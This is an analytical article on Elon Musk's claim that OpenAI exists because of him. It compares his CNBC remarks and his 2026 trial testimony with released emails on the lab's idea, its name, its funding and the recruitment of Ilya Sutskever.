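# Elon Musk's claim "I am the reason OpenAI exists"

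## What Musk said, how he repeated it, and how OpenAI replied

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has claimed since 2023 that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, owes its existence to him. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. He left in 2018, fell out with the people who stayed, and later sued them. He made the best-known version of the claim on 16 May 2023, when David Faber of the television network CNBC interviewed him at Tesla's factory in Austin. When Faber remarked that Musk had been "one of the big contributors early on", Musk replied, "I am the reason OpenAI exists."

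A little later in the transcript that CNBC (2023) released, Faber says that Musk helped create OpenAI. "More than helped," Musk answers. "It wouldn't exist without me." The CNBC claim consists of this statement and his earlier one that he is the reason OpenAI exists.

Musk gave three reasons for the claim. He said he had come up with the name, which he said referred to open source (software whose code anyone may use). He had been "instrumental in recruiting the key scientists and engineers", above all the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who wavered several times before joining. And he had given money, "on the order of $50 million", though he mentioned the sum only because Faber asked. Musk did not say outright on CNBC that the laboratory was his idea, but he implied it with a story. He said Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, had brushed aside his worries about the dangers of AI, and he had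 asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source nonprofit.

In the interview, Musk also called Sutskever's arrival "the linchpin for OpenAI being ultimately successful", which is somewhat at odds with his claim. If he is right, Sutskever was indispensable too, at least to OpenAI's success.

### OpenAI and its founders

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, then ran Y Combinator (YC), which invested in start-ups. The other founders included Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, Sutskever, who came from Google, and the researchers John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Axios' *OpenAI uses Musk's emails to challenge his lawsuit* (2024) describes the founders as Musk and "a half-dozen others". They all worried about Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind and employed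 a large share of the field's best researchers. Time (2026) describes the motive as a fear that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it.

Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published on 13 December 2024. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company inside the nonprofit that could pay investors limited profits, and Microsoft became its most important backer. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. By the time he spoke to Faber, he was both a disappointed donor and a rival, and OpenAI's leaders have had their own commercial reason to play down his role.

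### The wording from 2023 to 2026

Three months before the interview, Musk had claimed much less credit. On 17 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had begun as an open-source nonprofit to offset Google, "which is why I named it 'Open' AI", and that Microsoft now effectively controlled it. In that tweet he takes personal credit only for the name. A month later he asked how a nonprofit to which he had donated about $100 million could have become a company worth $30 billion. Fortune (2023) printed both tweets along with Altman's response on a podcast: "Most of that is not true, and I think Elon knows that." Altman also denied that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In the remarks Fortune quoted, he did not address who chose the name. When Faber interviewed Musk in May, Musk estimated his donations at half the figure he had given in March.

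Musk first sued in February 2024, in a California state court. Reuters reported that he accused OpenAI of breaching a founding agreement to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, which presupposes that he founded the laboratory with somebody else. He replaced that suit in August 2024 with a federal one, *Musk v. Altman*, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying "a shared vision", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) summarised it. In both suits Musk is a principal founder who acted with others, which is a weaker claim than the one he had made to Faber and much weaker than what he later said on the witness stand.

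Musk began testifying in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people," he told the jury, adding that he had "taught them everything I know" and "provided all of the initial funding". Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* took this to mean that OpenAI was his brainchild, which seems a fair reading.

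Only the claim about the name was unchanged from the CNBC version. Musk now listed the idea first, though in 2023 he had only implied that it was his. He had called himself "instrumental" in the recruiting, and now he said he had done it. He also added the claim about teaching. The largest change concerned the money. He had told Faber how much he gave, but not what share of the funding that was, and now he claimed "all of the initial funding". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published an extract from Brockman's notes of November 2017 in which Musk complains that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". This means somebody else paid the other 30%, although the figure covers the first two years and does not settle who paid in the first weeks.

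Musk also counted his contacts among his contributions. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports him saying that to get computing power, OpenAI depended on his connections with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and that only he could get Nadella to pick up the phone. He also returned to his quarrel with Page, in words close to those he used in 2023: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" Page's complaint was that Musk cared more about humans than about machines. Their quarrel explains why Musk wanted such a laboratory but gives little information about who else wanted one.

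He also told the jury that he could have started OpenAI as a business and "specifically chose not to". An email in OpenAI's December 2024 timeline makes that hard to accept as it stands. Altman had written to him on 20 November 2015 with a plan for a nonprofit. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and suggested an ordinary American company with a nonprofit alongside it: "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit."

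Under cross-examination, William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, put it to Musk that he had pledged $1 billion and paid $38 million. Ruwitch (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that Musk replied he had also contributed his reputation. "These things have value," he said, and he estimated his total contribution, including cash and intangibles, at more than $100 million. That may be a reasonable way to value a famous backer, but it is a different claim from having provided all of the funding. On the third day he returned to the founding itself, again using the first person singular. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, quotes him as saying that he thought he "had started a nonprofit" and that the others stole it.

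Musk has continued to tell the story since the trial, in milder terms. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, that he had backed OpenAI's creation to offset Google's hold on AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). "Backed" is the newspaper's word, so it reveals little about how Musk described his role. A fuller version appeared on the Chinese site Sina on 7 November 2026. In *马斯克重提OpenAI往事，称Anthropic创始人因不信任奥特曼离开*, the commentator 德卤爱开车 (2026) quoted Musk as saying that the idea, the name and the key recruits were his and that he had provided almost all of the money at the start. "Almost all" is more cautious than his testimony. But the commentator gives no date or occasion for the remark, which may predate the trial, so it is poor evidence that Musk has retreated.

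### What OpenAI disputed and what it let stand

OpenAI published its main public answer on 5 March 2024, within days of the first lawsuit, as a blog post with emails from 2015 to 2018 (OpenAI, 2024). Five founders signed it: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba.

The March 2024 post disputes Musk's account of his donations, his aims and his departure. It says he gave less than $45 million, while other donors gave more than $90 million. According to the post, in 2017 he wanted majority ownership of a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board and the job of chief executive, and he stopped funding OpenAI while the founders were still negotiating. The post attributes his departure to a dispute over control rather than a principled objection to profit, saying that the others refused him control, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and he left saying their chance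 of success was zero.

The five do not deny that Musk was a founder, and they call him someone "who inspired us to aim higher". They do not say who thought of the laboratory or who coined its name. Sutskever does not mention who recruited him, though he was in a better position than anyone to correct Musk on that point. They do dispute what the name means. Musk had told Faber that "open" referred to open source. The post quotes an early email in which Sutskever told Musk that it meant sharing the benefits of AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied, "Yup".

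This silence is some evidence for Musk's claim, though weaker than his supporters might like. He was suing over broken promises, so his opponents could answer him without arguing about whose idea OpenAI was. One sentence in the post does touch on that question: "When starting OpenAI in late 2015, Greg and Sam had initially planned to raise ...". According to the post, Musk then urged them to announce $1 billion. This account has Brockman and Altman starting OpenAI and Musk enlarging their existing plan. Five interested parties wrote it eight years after the event, so it proves little by itself, but it does not credit Musk with everything. Nine months later, in its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI was still expressing "gratitude for his early contributions".

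### Altman's text of February 2023

Altman had conceded a large part of the claim in private a year before the dispute reached a court. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the exchange, which became public through the lawsuit. Altman wrote to Musk on 18 February 2023, the day after the tweet about the name. He recalled a television interview in which Musk had talked about the pain of being attacked by his own heroes. Altman said that Musk was his hero and that the attacks on OpenAI felt the same way. He admitted that OpenAI had got some things wrong, thanked Musk for everything he had done to help, and added, "i dont think openai would have happened without you".

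Musk apologised for any hurt, "but the fate of civilization is at stake". He did not address the remark about the founding. Altman agreed about the stakes, asked what OpenAI should do differently, and said he could not see how attacks on Twitter helped. He also promised that OpenAI's hiring would not hurt Tesla. Three months later, Musk made much the same point about the founding when he told Faber, "I am the reason OpenAI exists".

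This message is the best single piece of evidence for the CNBC claim. Altman was there in 2015, and he wrote it before there was a lawsuit and against his own interest as head of OpenAI. But he was also trying to calm an angry and powerful critic, and people in that position tend to be generous with credit. Nine days earlier, in another message published by Internal Tech Emails, he had asked whether it would be a good idea "to tweet something nice about Elon". His message was therefore probably warmer than a considered judgement would have been, though that does not make it insincere.

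Its content also has limits. Musk objected when Faber used the word "helped", but Altman used "help" and "would have happened without you" in the same sentence and evidently saw no conflict between them.

### The lawsuit and the verdict

By the time of the trial, Musk was suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust (using assets given for a charitable purpose for other ends) and unjust enrichment (profiting from this), and Microsoft for aiding the breach. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in its defence that his donations had come without conditions and that it could not have competed with Google DeepMind without restructuring.

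On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI because Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. He filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024, and the law allowed three years for the first claim and two for the second (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The claims were therefore too late if he had learned of the alleged wrong before 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, respectively.

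MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) reported before the jury retired that the verdict form had eight questions. According to Exlitem, the jurors answered "yes" to question 1, which was whether the deadline barred the claim of breach of trust, so they skipped the questions about individual fault and went to question 3. They also answered "yes" to that question, which was whether the deadline barred the claim of unjust enrichment, and under the form's instructions they stopped there. They never reached the claim against Microsoft. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also didn't reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly himself by trying to hire away its staff for a rival.

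The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 26 May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on separate claims under competition law.

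So the court did not decide who deserves credit for founding OpenAI. Even if Musk had sued in time, the case would have depended on what the donors and founders had promised one another and what became of the money. A donor who had joined somebody else's project could have brought the same complaint. The trial did add evidence about who deserves credit, in sworn testimony and many old emails, texts and notes.

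### Two readings of the claim

"I am the reason OpenAI exists" can mean two things, and Musk moves between them.

On the first reading, Musk's claim means that OpenAI would not have been founded without him. Musk said this directly ("It wouldn't exist without me"), and Altman said the same in his text. Several people can be necessary at once, so the claim can be true of Musk and also of Altman or Sutskever. No document can prove outright what would have happened without Musk, but it is useful to know whether the others had already begun when he came in, whether they could have found the money elsewhere, and whether Sutskever would have left Google for a laboratory without Musk behind it. The name, which Musk cited first in support of his claim on CNBC, hardly matters on this reading, since the same laboratory could have opened under another one.

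The second reading is that Musk was the sole source of OpenAI's idea, people and money. His April 2026 testimony comes very close to saying this, and the definite article in "the reason" also suggests it. This claim is much easier to disprove than the first, because it is false if a substantial part of any one of the three came from someone else, and the emails can show that directly. For example, Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's message of 25 May 2015 asking Musk whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI".

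## Who proposed the lab and who named it

Musk traces the idea for OpenAI to his own conversations with Larry Page rather than to that email from Altman. He testified that at a 2015 meeting, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and called him a "speciesist" when he worried about the risks (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk concluded that "we've got to have some counterpoint to Google" (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026, *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*).

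Roytburg dates the meeting only to 2015. If Page made the remark after May, Altman had already proposed a rival to Google. If Page made it earlier, Musk had a motive before Altman wrote to him, but may not yet have had a plan.

### Altman's emails of May and June 2015

Altman's message is the earliest released document about founding the laboratory. On the evening of 25 May, he wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and thought it could get many of the top 50 or so people to work on it. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and that the staff could earn what they might at a successful start-up. Two hours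 later, according to the copy that Internal Tech Emails published, Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation."

Altman's email already contains two parts of the plan that Musk later described on CNBC, the nonprofit and the rivalry with Google. Musk's reply also doesn't read as if the proposal had originally been his, although four words sent late in the evening are weak evidence.

A month later Altman emailed Musk a five-point plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces. He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View, California. Five people would govern the lab. The newsletter's copy has three names blacked out, but *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released emails, lists all five: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook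 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. The researchers would get a competitive salary and a stake in YC, so that their profit did not depend on what they built.

In June 2015, Altman hoped Musk would do more than sit on the governing group, ideally visiting about once a month. If Musk had no time for that, his public support would still help with recruiting. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all." At that point Altman was providing the building, the pay scheme and the structure, and Musk was one of five members of the governing group.

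The emails record only part of what passed between the two men. In his June message, Altman refers to "the regulation letter" as something Musk already knows about. Neither of them mentioned a letter in the May exchange, so they had evidently discussed it elsewhere. Musk testified that in 2015 he had "many dinners with many people talking about AI safety", including Altman. Musk may well have said at one of these dinners that the world needed a counterweight to Google, and Altman may then have turned the idea into a proposal. But in the May email, Altman presents the idea as his own and does not refer to anything Musk had said.

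Musk also told the jury that he would have created an open-source nonprofit "with or without" Altman and Brockman, but that he was glad at the time that they were doing it with him. Nobody can test whether he would have done it without them, but he concedes that they did it together. He also described it that way soon after the events. In April 2016, after explaining to his chief of staff why no single company or person should control AI, he wrote, "That is why we created OpenAI."

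The documents therefore show that Altman made the first proposal and Musk accepted it. Only an earlier conversation could support Musk's testimony that he came up with the idea, and even then Altman would have been the one who turned it into a plan. None of this contradicts the weaker claim that OpenAI needed Musk. By the autumn Altman was asking him to pay for much of the project, which gave Musk the power to change it.

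### How Musk changed the plan

When he asked for money in October 2015, Altman also proposed that he and Musk be the first two members of a "Safety Board", with perhaps three more people joining over the following year. The board would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." He did not want to fund something that turned out to go in the wrong direction, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

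Altman sent a firmer plan on 20 November. The laboratory would be a Delaware nonprofit named YC AI. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and add two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

Musk did not comment on the safety rule. He objected that the laboratory should be "independent from (but supported by) YC, not what sounds like a subsidiary". He also thought that giving researchers YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary would muddle their incentives, and he suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. OpenAI published the exchange as proof that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start.

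But within days, after what he called a "great call" with Brockman, Musk wrote to Altman proposing an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity under American law. It would still aim to take in more money than it spent, but the surplus would go into its reserves. Brockman mentioned in an email of 22 November that they had spoken by phone earlier that day, so Musk probably wrote to Altman that day or soon after.

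Musk testified that he chose a charity over a business, and this second proposal makes that easier to believe than the email of 20 November does on its own. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* that OpenAI's lawyer cross-examined him about his emails on a for-profit form, and that Musk complained the questions were "designed to trick me essentially". He had some reason to resist a simple answer, since he had recommended both forms in quick succession. But he did not originate the charitable form, since Altman had suggested a nonprofit in May and again on 20 November.

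Musk's demand for independence had a more lasting effect. The YC version of the laboratory was well advanced by then. On 22 November Brockman showed Musk the template for the job offers he was already sending out in the name of YC Research, YC's research arm. Three weeks later OpenAI opened as a separate organisation. The announcement, republished by the Future of Life Institute (2015), lists YC Research as one of nine donors. Musk had asked for something very close to this, a laboratory that YC supported but did not own.

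In the email proposing the charity, Musk also offered the laboratory huge amounts of sensor data from Tesla's cars, SpaceX stock for employees who wanted it, and as much of his time as would be useful. He said he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", which would be "a shocker to many". Until then he had apparently meant to stay in the background. He also called himself "super impressed with everyone so far", which sounds like something a backer would say on meeting a team that other people had put together. After that email he behaved much more like a founder.

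Musk certainly did so with the announcement. Brockman had sent him an early draft on 22 November. Musk wanted it to focus less on YC, appeal more to the general public and promise far more money, with a longer version for possible recruits. On the morning of 8 December he sent Altman three opening paragraphs of his own. He wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract talent, and added, "Not sure Greg totally gets that."

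About an hour later, Altman returned an edited version. He left Musk's first and third paragraphs unchanged and rewrote the second, in which Musk had written that the power of AI should not be "overly concentrated" and should evolve toward the future that "the sum of humanity" wanted. Altman cut the part about the sum of humanity and added that a laboratory without financial obligations could focus on doing good. He kept Musk's phrase "in the spirit of liberty".

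The opening sentence changed little before publication. In his draft, Musk gave the goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". The published text kept the goal but changed that phrase to "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015).

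The Verge concludes that Musk "largely drafted OpenAI's mission". That fairly describes the wording, though some of it may have come from Brockman's earlier draft. The ideas are harder to credit to Musk. Altman had written in May that the technology should belong to the world, and in June that its purpose should be "individual empowerment", which is fairly close to the "individual human wills" of Musk's draft.

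### From Freemind to OpenAI

Musk gave the jury two accounts of how the laboratory got its name, both on the same day. He said he had come up with it, but he also said it came about "as the result of discussions with Greg, Sam, and Ilya", in which they considered several names and OpenAI was the one that made sense to him. The emails fit the second account better, at least until the last step in choosing the name.

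Once Musk had rejected the idea of a YC subsidiary, the name YC AI no longer suited the project. On 22 November Brockman told Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about new names and wanted his input. Musk's first suggestion, made in his email to Altman about the independent charity, was "Freemind". He said the name conveyed a digital intelligence that would be "freely available to all", in contrast to DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

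Altman suggested the name "Axon", the word for the fibre that carries signals out of a nerve cell, or a name connected with the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Musk was open to a Turing name if it did not sound too ominous. But he wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because that sounded "too much like we are replacing humans". According to Digital Today, Musk's side submitted these emails as evidence.

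On the afternoon of 23 November Brockman sent Musk the three best names he and Altman had thought of the night before: Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) has the whole exchange. Musk answered within the hour that Axon was the best but "a bit too biological", and that it sounded like the oil company Exxon. He was still undecided about Freemind, partly because it reminded him of Freeman, the scientist hero of the video game *Half-Life*. Brockman conceded the point about Exxon and offered "Cogito", Latin for "I think", which he and Altman liked a lot.

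Musk replied at 1:02 the next morning that Cogito was "kinda cute" and that, although most people would miss the Latin, the ones they wanted to hire would get it. He wrote, "I'd support that." Brockman also asked Sutskever that day what he thought of the name. So the leading candidate on 24 November was a name Brockman and Altman had come up with. The headline of an article by Musumeci (2026), in *Freemind, Axon, Freethink*, adds another name that Musk and Altman considered.

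On 3 December, Musk wrote, "We could call this the Open AI Institute." On 8 December, he and Altman exchanged drafts that both began with the name OpenAI. The laboratory's articles of incorporation are dated the same day.

Musk's email of 3 December is good evidence for his claim about the name. He suggested the words "Open" and "AI" just before the laboratory adopted them. Somebody else may have dropped "Institute", and the words may have come up in conversation first, but none of the other founders' suggestions in these emails is close to the final name. Musk probably did name OpenAI, though Brockman and Altman had done at least as much of the searching for a name.

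Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur outside the group, gives a rival account. He bought the domain open.ai in March 2015. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Wins Trademark Case Against Open Artificial Intelligence*, his company argued in a trademark case that he had used the name "Open AI" for nearly nine months before the announcement. Courthouse News reported his claim that Altman had asked him at a meeting in 2015 to change his business's name. If the meeting took place before 3 December, Altman knew the name before Musk suggested it. According to the Daily Journal, Ravine also argued that he was the true founder of OpenAI and of its mission to share technology with the public.

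Ravine lost in July 2025, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's trial, found that he had made no "bona fide use" of the trademark. She also found that he had obtained his registration by fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that represented OpenAI. Ravine's side planned an appeal. The ruling was about who could use the name in business, so it doesn't settle who first thought of it, but it gives little reason to trust Ravine's word over the emails.

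### What "open" meant

Musk told the jury he thought OpenAI was the right name because "open" stood for open source. The emails from the weeks when he was choosing a name are less specific. He liked the name Freemind because everyone would be able to use the AI, which is possible without publishing its code. In his June 2015 plan, Altman had left the matter undecided, with an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back.

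In public, though, the founders encouraged Musk's reading. The Kurzweil Library reported the launch under a subtitle about "open-sourcing AI development". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, took the same message from the founders' interviews. On 2 January 2016 he wrote to Musk that he had seen Musk, Altman and others "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". He warned that this would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces his message, which earlier releases had printed without his name.

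Musk forwarded the essay to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered in under an hour. He explained that it was about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and said that "open" referred to the benefits of AI and not necessarily to the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

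OpenAI perhaps made too much of that word in its March 2024 post. Musk sent it a month after suggesting the name, so it does not show what he had meant by "open" on 3 December. It does show that he knew early on that a co-founder expected the sharing to stop, and that he did not object. In March 2016, Brockman asked him to approve some answers for the magazine *Wired*, one of which said that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might later hold back a dangerous technology. Musk replied, "Sounds good." These two replies, sent within three months, weaken any argument by Musk that the name was a promise to publish everything.

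In March 2024 Altman said that he would "pick a different name" for OpenAI if he could go back, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman said he'd 'pick a different name' for OpenAI* (2024). On the first day of Musk's testimony, Gonzalez Rogers told OpenAI's lawyers that they seemed to be suggesting the name had not referred to open source, which might conflict with what OpenAI had said in another case. She advised them to talk to Quinn Emanuel and told them, "Do not take inconsistent positions in front of me," according to Lopatto and Robertson.

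## Who recruited Ilya Sutskever and the first team

More people can check Musk's claim about recruiting than his claims about the idea and the name, because the recruits can say who persuaded them. On CNBC, he called himself "instrumental" in the recruiting and called Sutskever's arrival the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. According to Musk, someone kept talking Sutskever out of joining, and Musk kept talking him back in. CNBC's transcript has a gap where that person's name should be.

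Musk gave the missing details that November on Lex Fridman's podcast. "It was mostly Demis on one side and me on the other," he said, meaning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes him calling it one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had. Testifying in 2026, he named different opponents. Reuters reported him saying that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had repeatedly tried to get Sutskever to stay. All three men may have tried, since Google owned DeepMind. But Musk doesn't mention anyone else recruiting on OpenAI's side in any of these versions.

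In 2015 Sutskever was a researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories. Three years earlier, at the University of Toronto, he had helped build AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs so much better than its rivals that much of the field adopted its method, deep learning. Researchers care a great deal about whom they work with, so his joining a new laboratory would make it credible to people who had good jobs elsewhere.

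### The dinner and the first offers

Brockman told the jury that when he was leaving the payments company Stripe, he told Altman he was thinking about "doing an AI thing", and Altman said he was too. That summer they went to a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as people can. Musk arrived an hour late, and Brockman got a lift home with Altman. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Brockman described Altman as being around much more than Musk in the early days. Brockman was a defendant alongside Altman and had a strong motive to describe it that way, but the emails from that autumn support his account of the daily work of recruiting.

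Brockman wrote to the candidates and sent them their contracts. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the template he showed Musk on 22 November, which offered a salary of $175,000. A separate letter promised 0.25% of each batch of start-ups that YC took on while the researcher was there, officially as payment for advising YC. Musk thought the template, which other people had drawn up, was fine, but he wanted the default to be a cash bonus that people could turn into stock in YC or possibly SpaceX.

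Those terms were modest by the standards of the field. In February 2016, when OpenAI was making its next round of offers, Brockman sent Musk figures for comparison. DeepMind had offered Schulman a total of $250,000 a year, and Schulman thought he could easily get $300,000. Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher whom Brockman hoped to hire, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.

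The YC stock narrowed the gap. Brockman valued 0.12% of it at about $125,000, after a steep discount because no one could sell it for eight years. At that rate, the founding team's 0.25% was worth roughly $260,000, so Schulman may not have taken a pay cut, at least on paper, while Zaremba took a very large one. The stock came from Altman's firm and stayed in the founding team's package despite Musk's earlier objection.

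Sutskever gave up the most. He testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). In his February 2016 email, Brockman gave no figure but referred to "the numbers they threw at Ilya", so Google had clearly made an unusual effort to keep him.

By late November, Altman and Brockman were treating Sutskever as one of them. In his plan of 20 November, Altman made Sutskever a director, and two days later Sutskever was helping to look for a new name. But he had not yet fully committed, and some of his doubts were about Musk. In early texts to Brockman, which Lopatto and Lawler quote, he guessed that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and worried that the work could become "very stressful", which would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it".

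These texts complicate Musk's story. Sutskever assumed Musk would fund the laboratory, which must have made it look more solid. But he also saw Musk's presence as a drawback, and someone other than Musk had to reassure him about it.

### The day of the announcement

At 11:30 a.m. on 11 December, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would try to kill OpenAI by making "massive counteroffers" to everyone there the next day. He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" the recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. Altman asked whether Musk objected to his raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated them all, but that a raise would signal that OpenAI meant to look after them.

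Musk replied, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He offered to call anyone who seemed at all uncertain, and said he had told Emma, presumably an assistant, that this was his "absolute top priority". At 12:15 Altman answered, "yes committed committed. just gave his word." Musk wrote back, "awesome", and Altman told him that everyone felt great and the news would go out at 1:30.

At 4:41 that afternoon Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and six others, including the computer-vision researcher Andrej Karpathy, to congratulate them on a great beginning. He told them their most important task was to recruit the best people, and suggested looking for brilliant students who had not yet finished their degrees. He offered to help where he could.

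In the released messages, Musk never answers the question about pay. But Brockman wrote in a February email that the day after the launch they raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked in return for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. So Altman proposed the defence against DeepMind, and he and Brockman seem to have carried it out.

Musk had to ask whether Sutskever had committed, so he can't have been the person who got the final yes. The exchange is weaker evidence about the weeks before. Musk offered to call the doubters "personally too", and "too" may mean that he had already been calling Sutskever, or only that his calls would add to Altman and Brockman's efforts. If Musk had persuaded Sutskever earlier, in person or by phone, these emails might well not mention it.

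### What the founders said under oath

Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that he was the one who finally got Sutskever to agree. According to Local News Matters, he said that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver", that the two of them talked several times, and that as the launch approached he pressed Sutskever and received a yes in a last-minute text message. This fits Altman's email, which says that Sutskever had given his word but not to whom. It also confirms Musk's statement that Sutskever wavered. Musk and Brockman disagree only about who persuaded him, and they may both be partly right, because Sutskever changed his mind several times and needed persuading each time.

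Sutskever testified a week later that his recruitment was "a big team effort" by Musk, Brockman, Altman and others, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). He also said he had regarded Musk at the time as one of the most capable chief executives in the world.

Sutskever's testimony is the most trustworthy on this point, because he knew who had persuaded him and had no obvious wish to flatter either side. In 2023 he had helped to remove Altman as chief executive, accusing him of a pattern of lying, and he left OpenAI the following year. He had a financial interest in the lawsuit, since he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, but it is hard to see how sharing the credit for his hiring would protect that stake. His description of "a big team effort" contradicts Musk's sworn statement that he "recruited the key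 people" if Musk meant that he did it alone, but it is compatible with the word "instrumental", which Musk had used on CNBC.

Altman's most direct remark about Musk and recruiting dates from September 2023, before the first lawsuit. On the podcast *In Good Company* he called Musk "a talent magnet and attention magnet, for sure", as Mollman reports. In court he said that he had thought incredibly highly of Musk in the early period, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). He also testified that Musk later "demotivated" some key researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale improved when Musk resigned (Wang reports both remarks). Brockman said that OpenAI laid off between five and ten people after Musk demanded a list of the staff and what each had contributed, and that this made recruiting harder. None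 of this counts against Musk's role in 2015, because someone can draw people to a laboratory and then make it an unpleasant place to work, which is roughly what Sutskever had feared.

Musk also told the jury that Page refused ever to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever. If that was why Page broke with him, then Page, who had lost Sutskever, thought Musk was responsible, which would be some evidence that he was. But this is Musk's account of Page's motive, and Page may have known little about what Brockman was doing.

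### Was Sutskever the linchpin?

Musk called Sutskever the linchpin of OpenAI's success, which is different from saying that it could not have opened without him. There is good evidence for the claim about success. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field still lacked the key ideas for building AI, that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", and that large computing clusters mattered less. If he was right, the first few researchers were most of what OpenAI had. Joshua Achiam, who joined as a researcher in its early years, testified that Sutskever and Brockman had been its "main leaders". *Achiam talked about the roles of Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever* (2026) reports that he described Sutskever as a "scientific visionary" and Brockman as the engineer who pushed to build the large systems that made the AI work. Even in this account, Sutskever shares credit for the early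 successes with Brockman, who says he recruited him.

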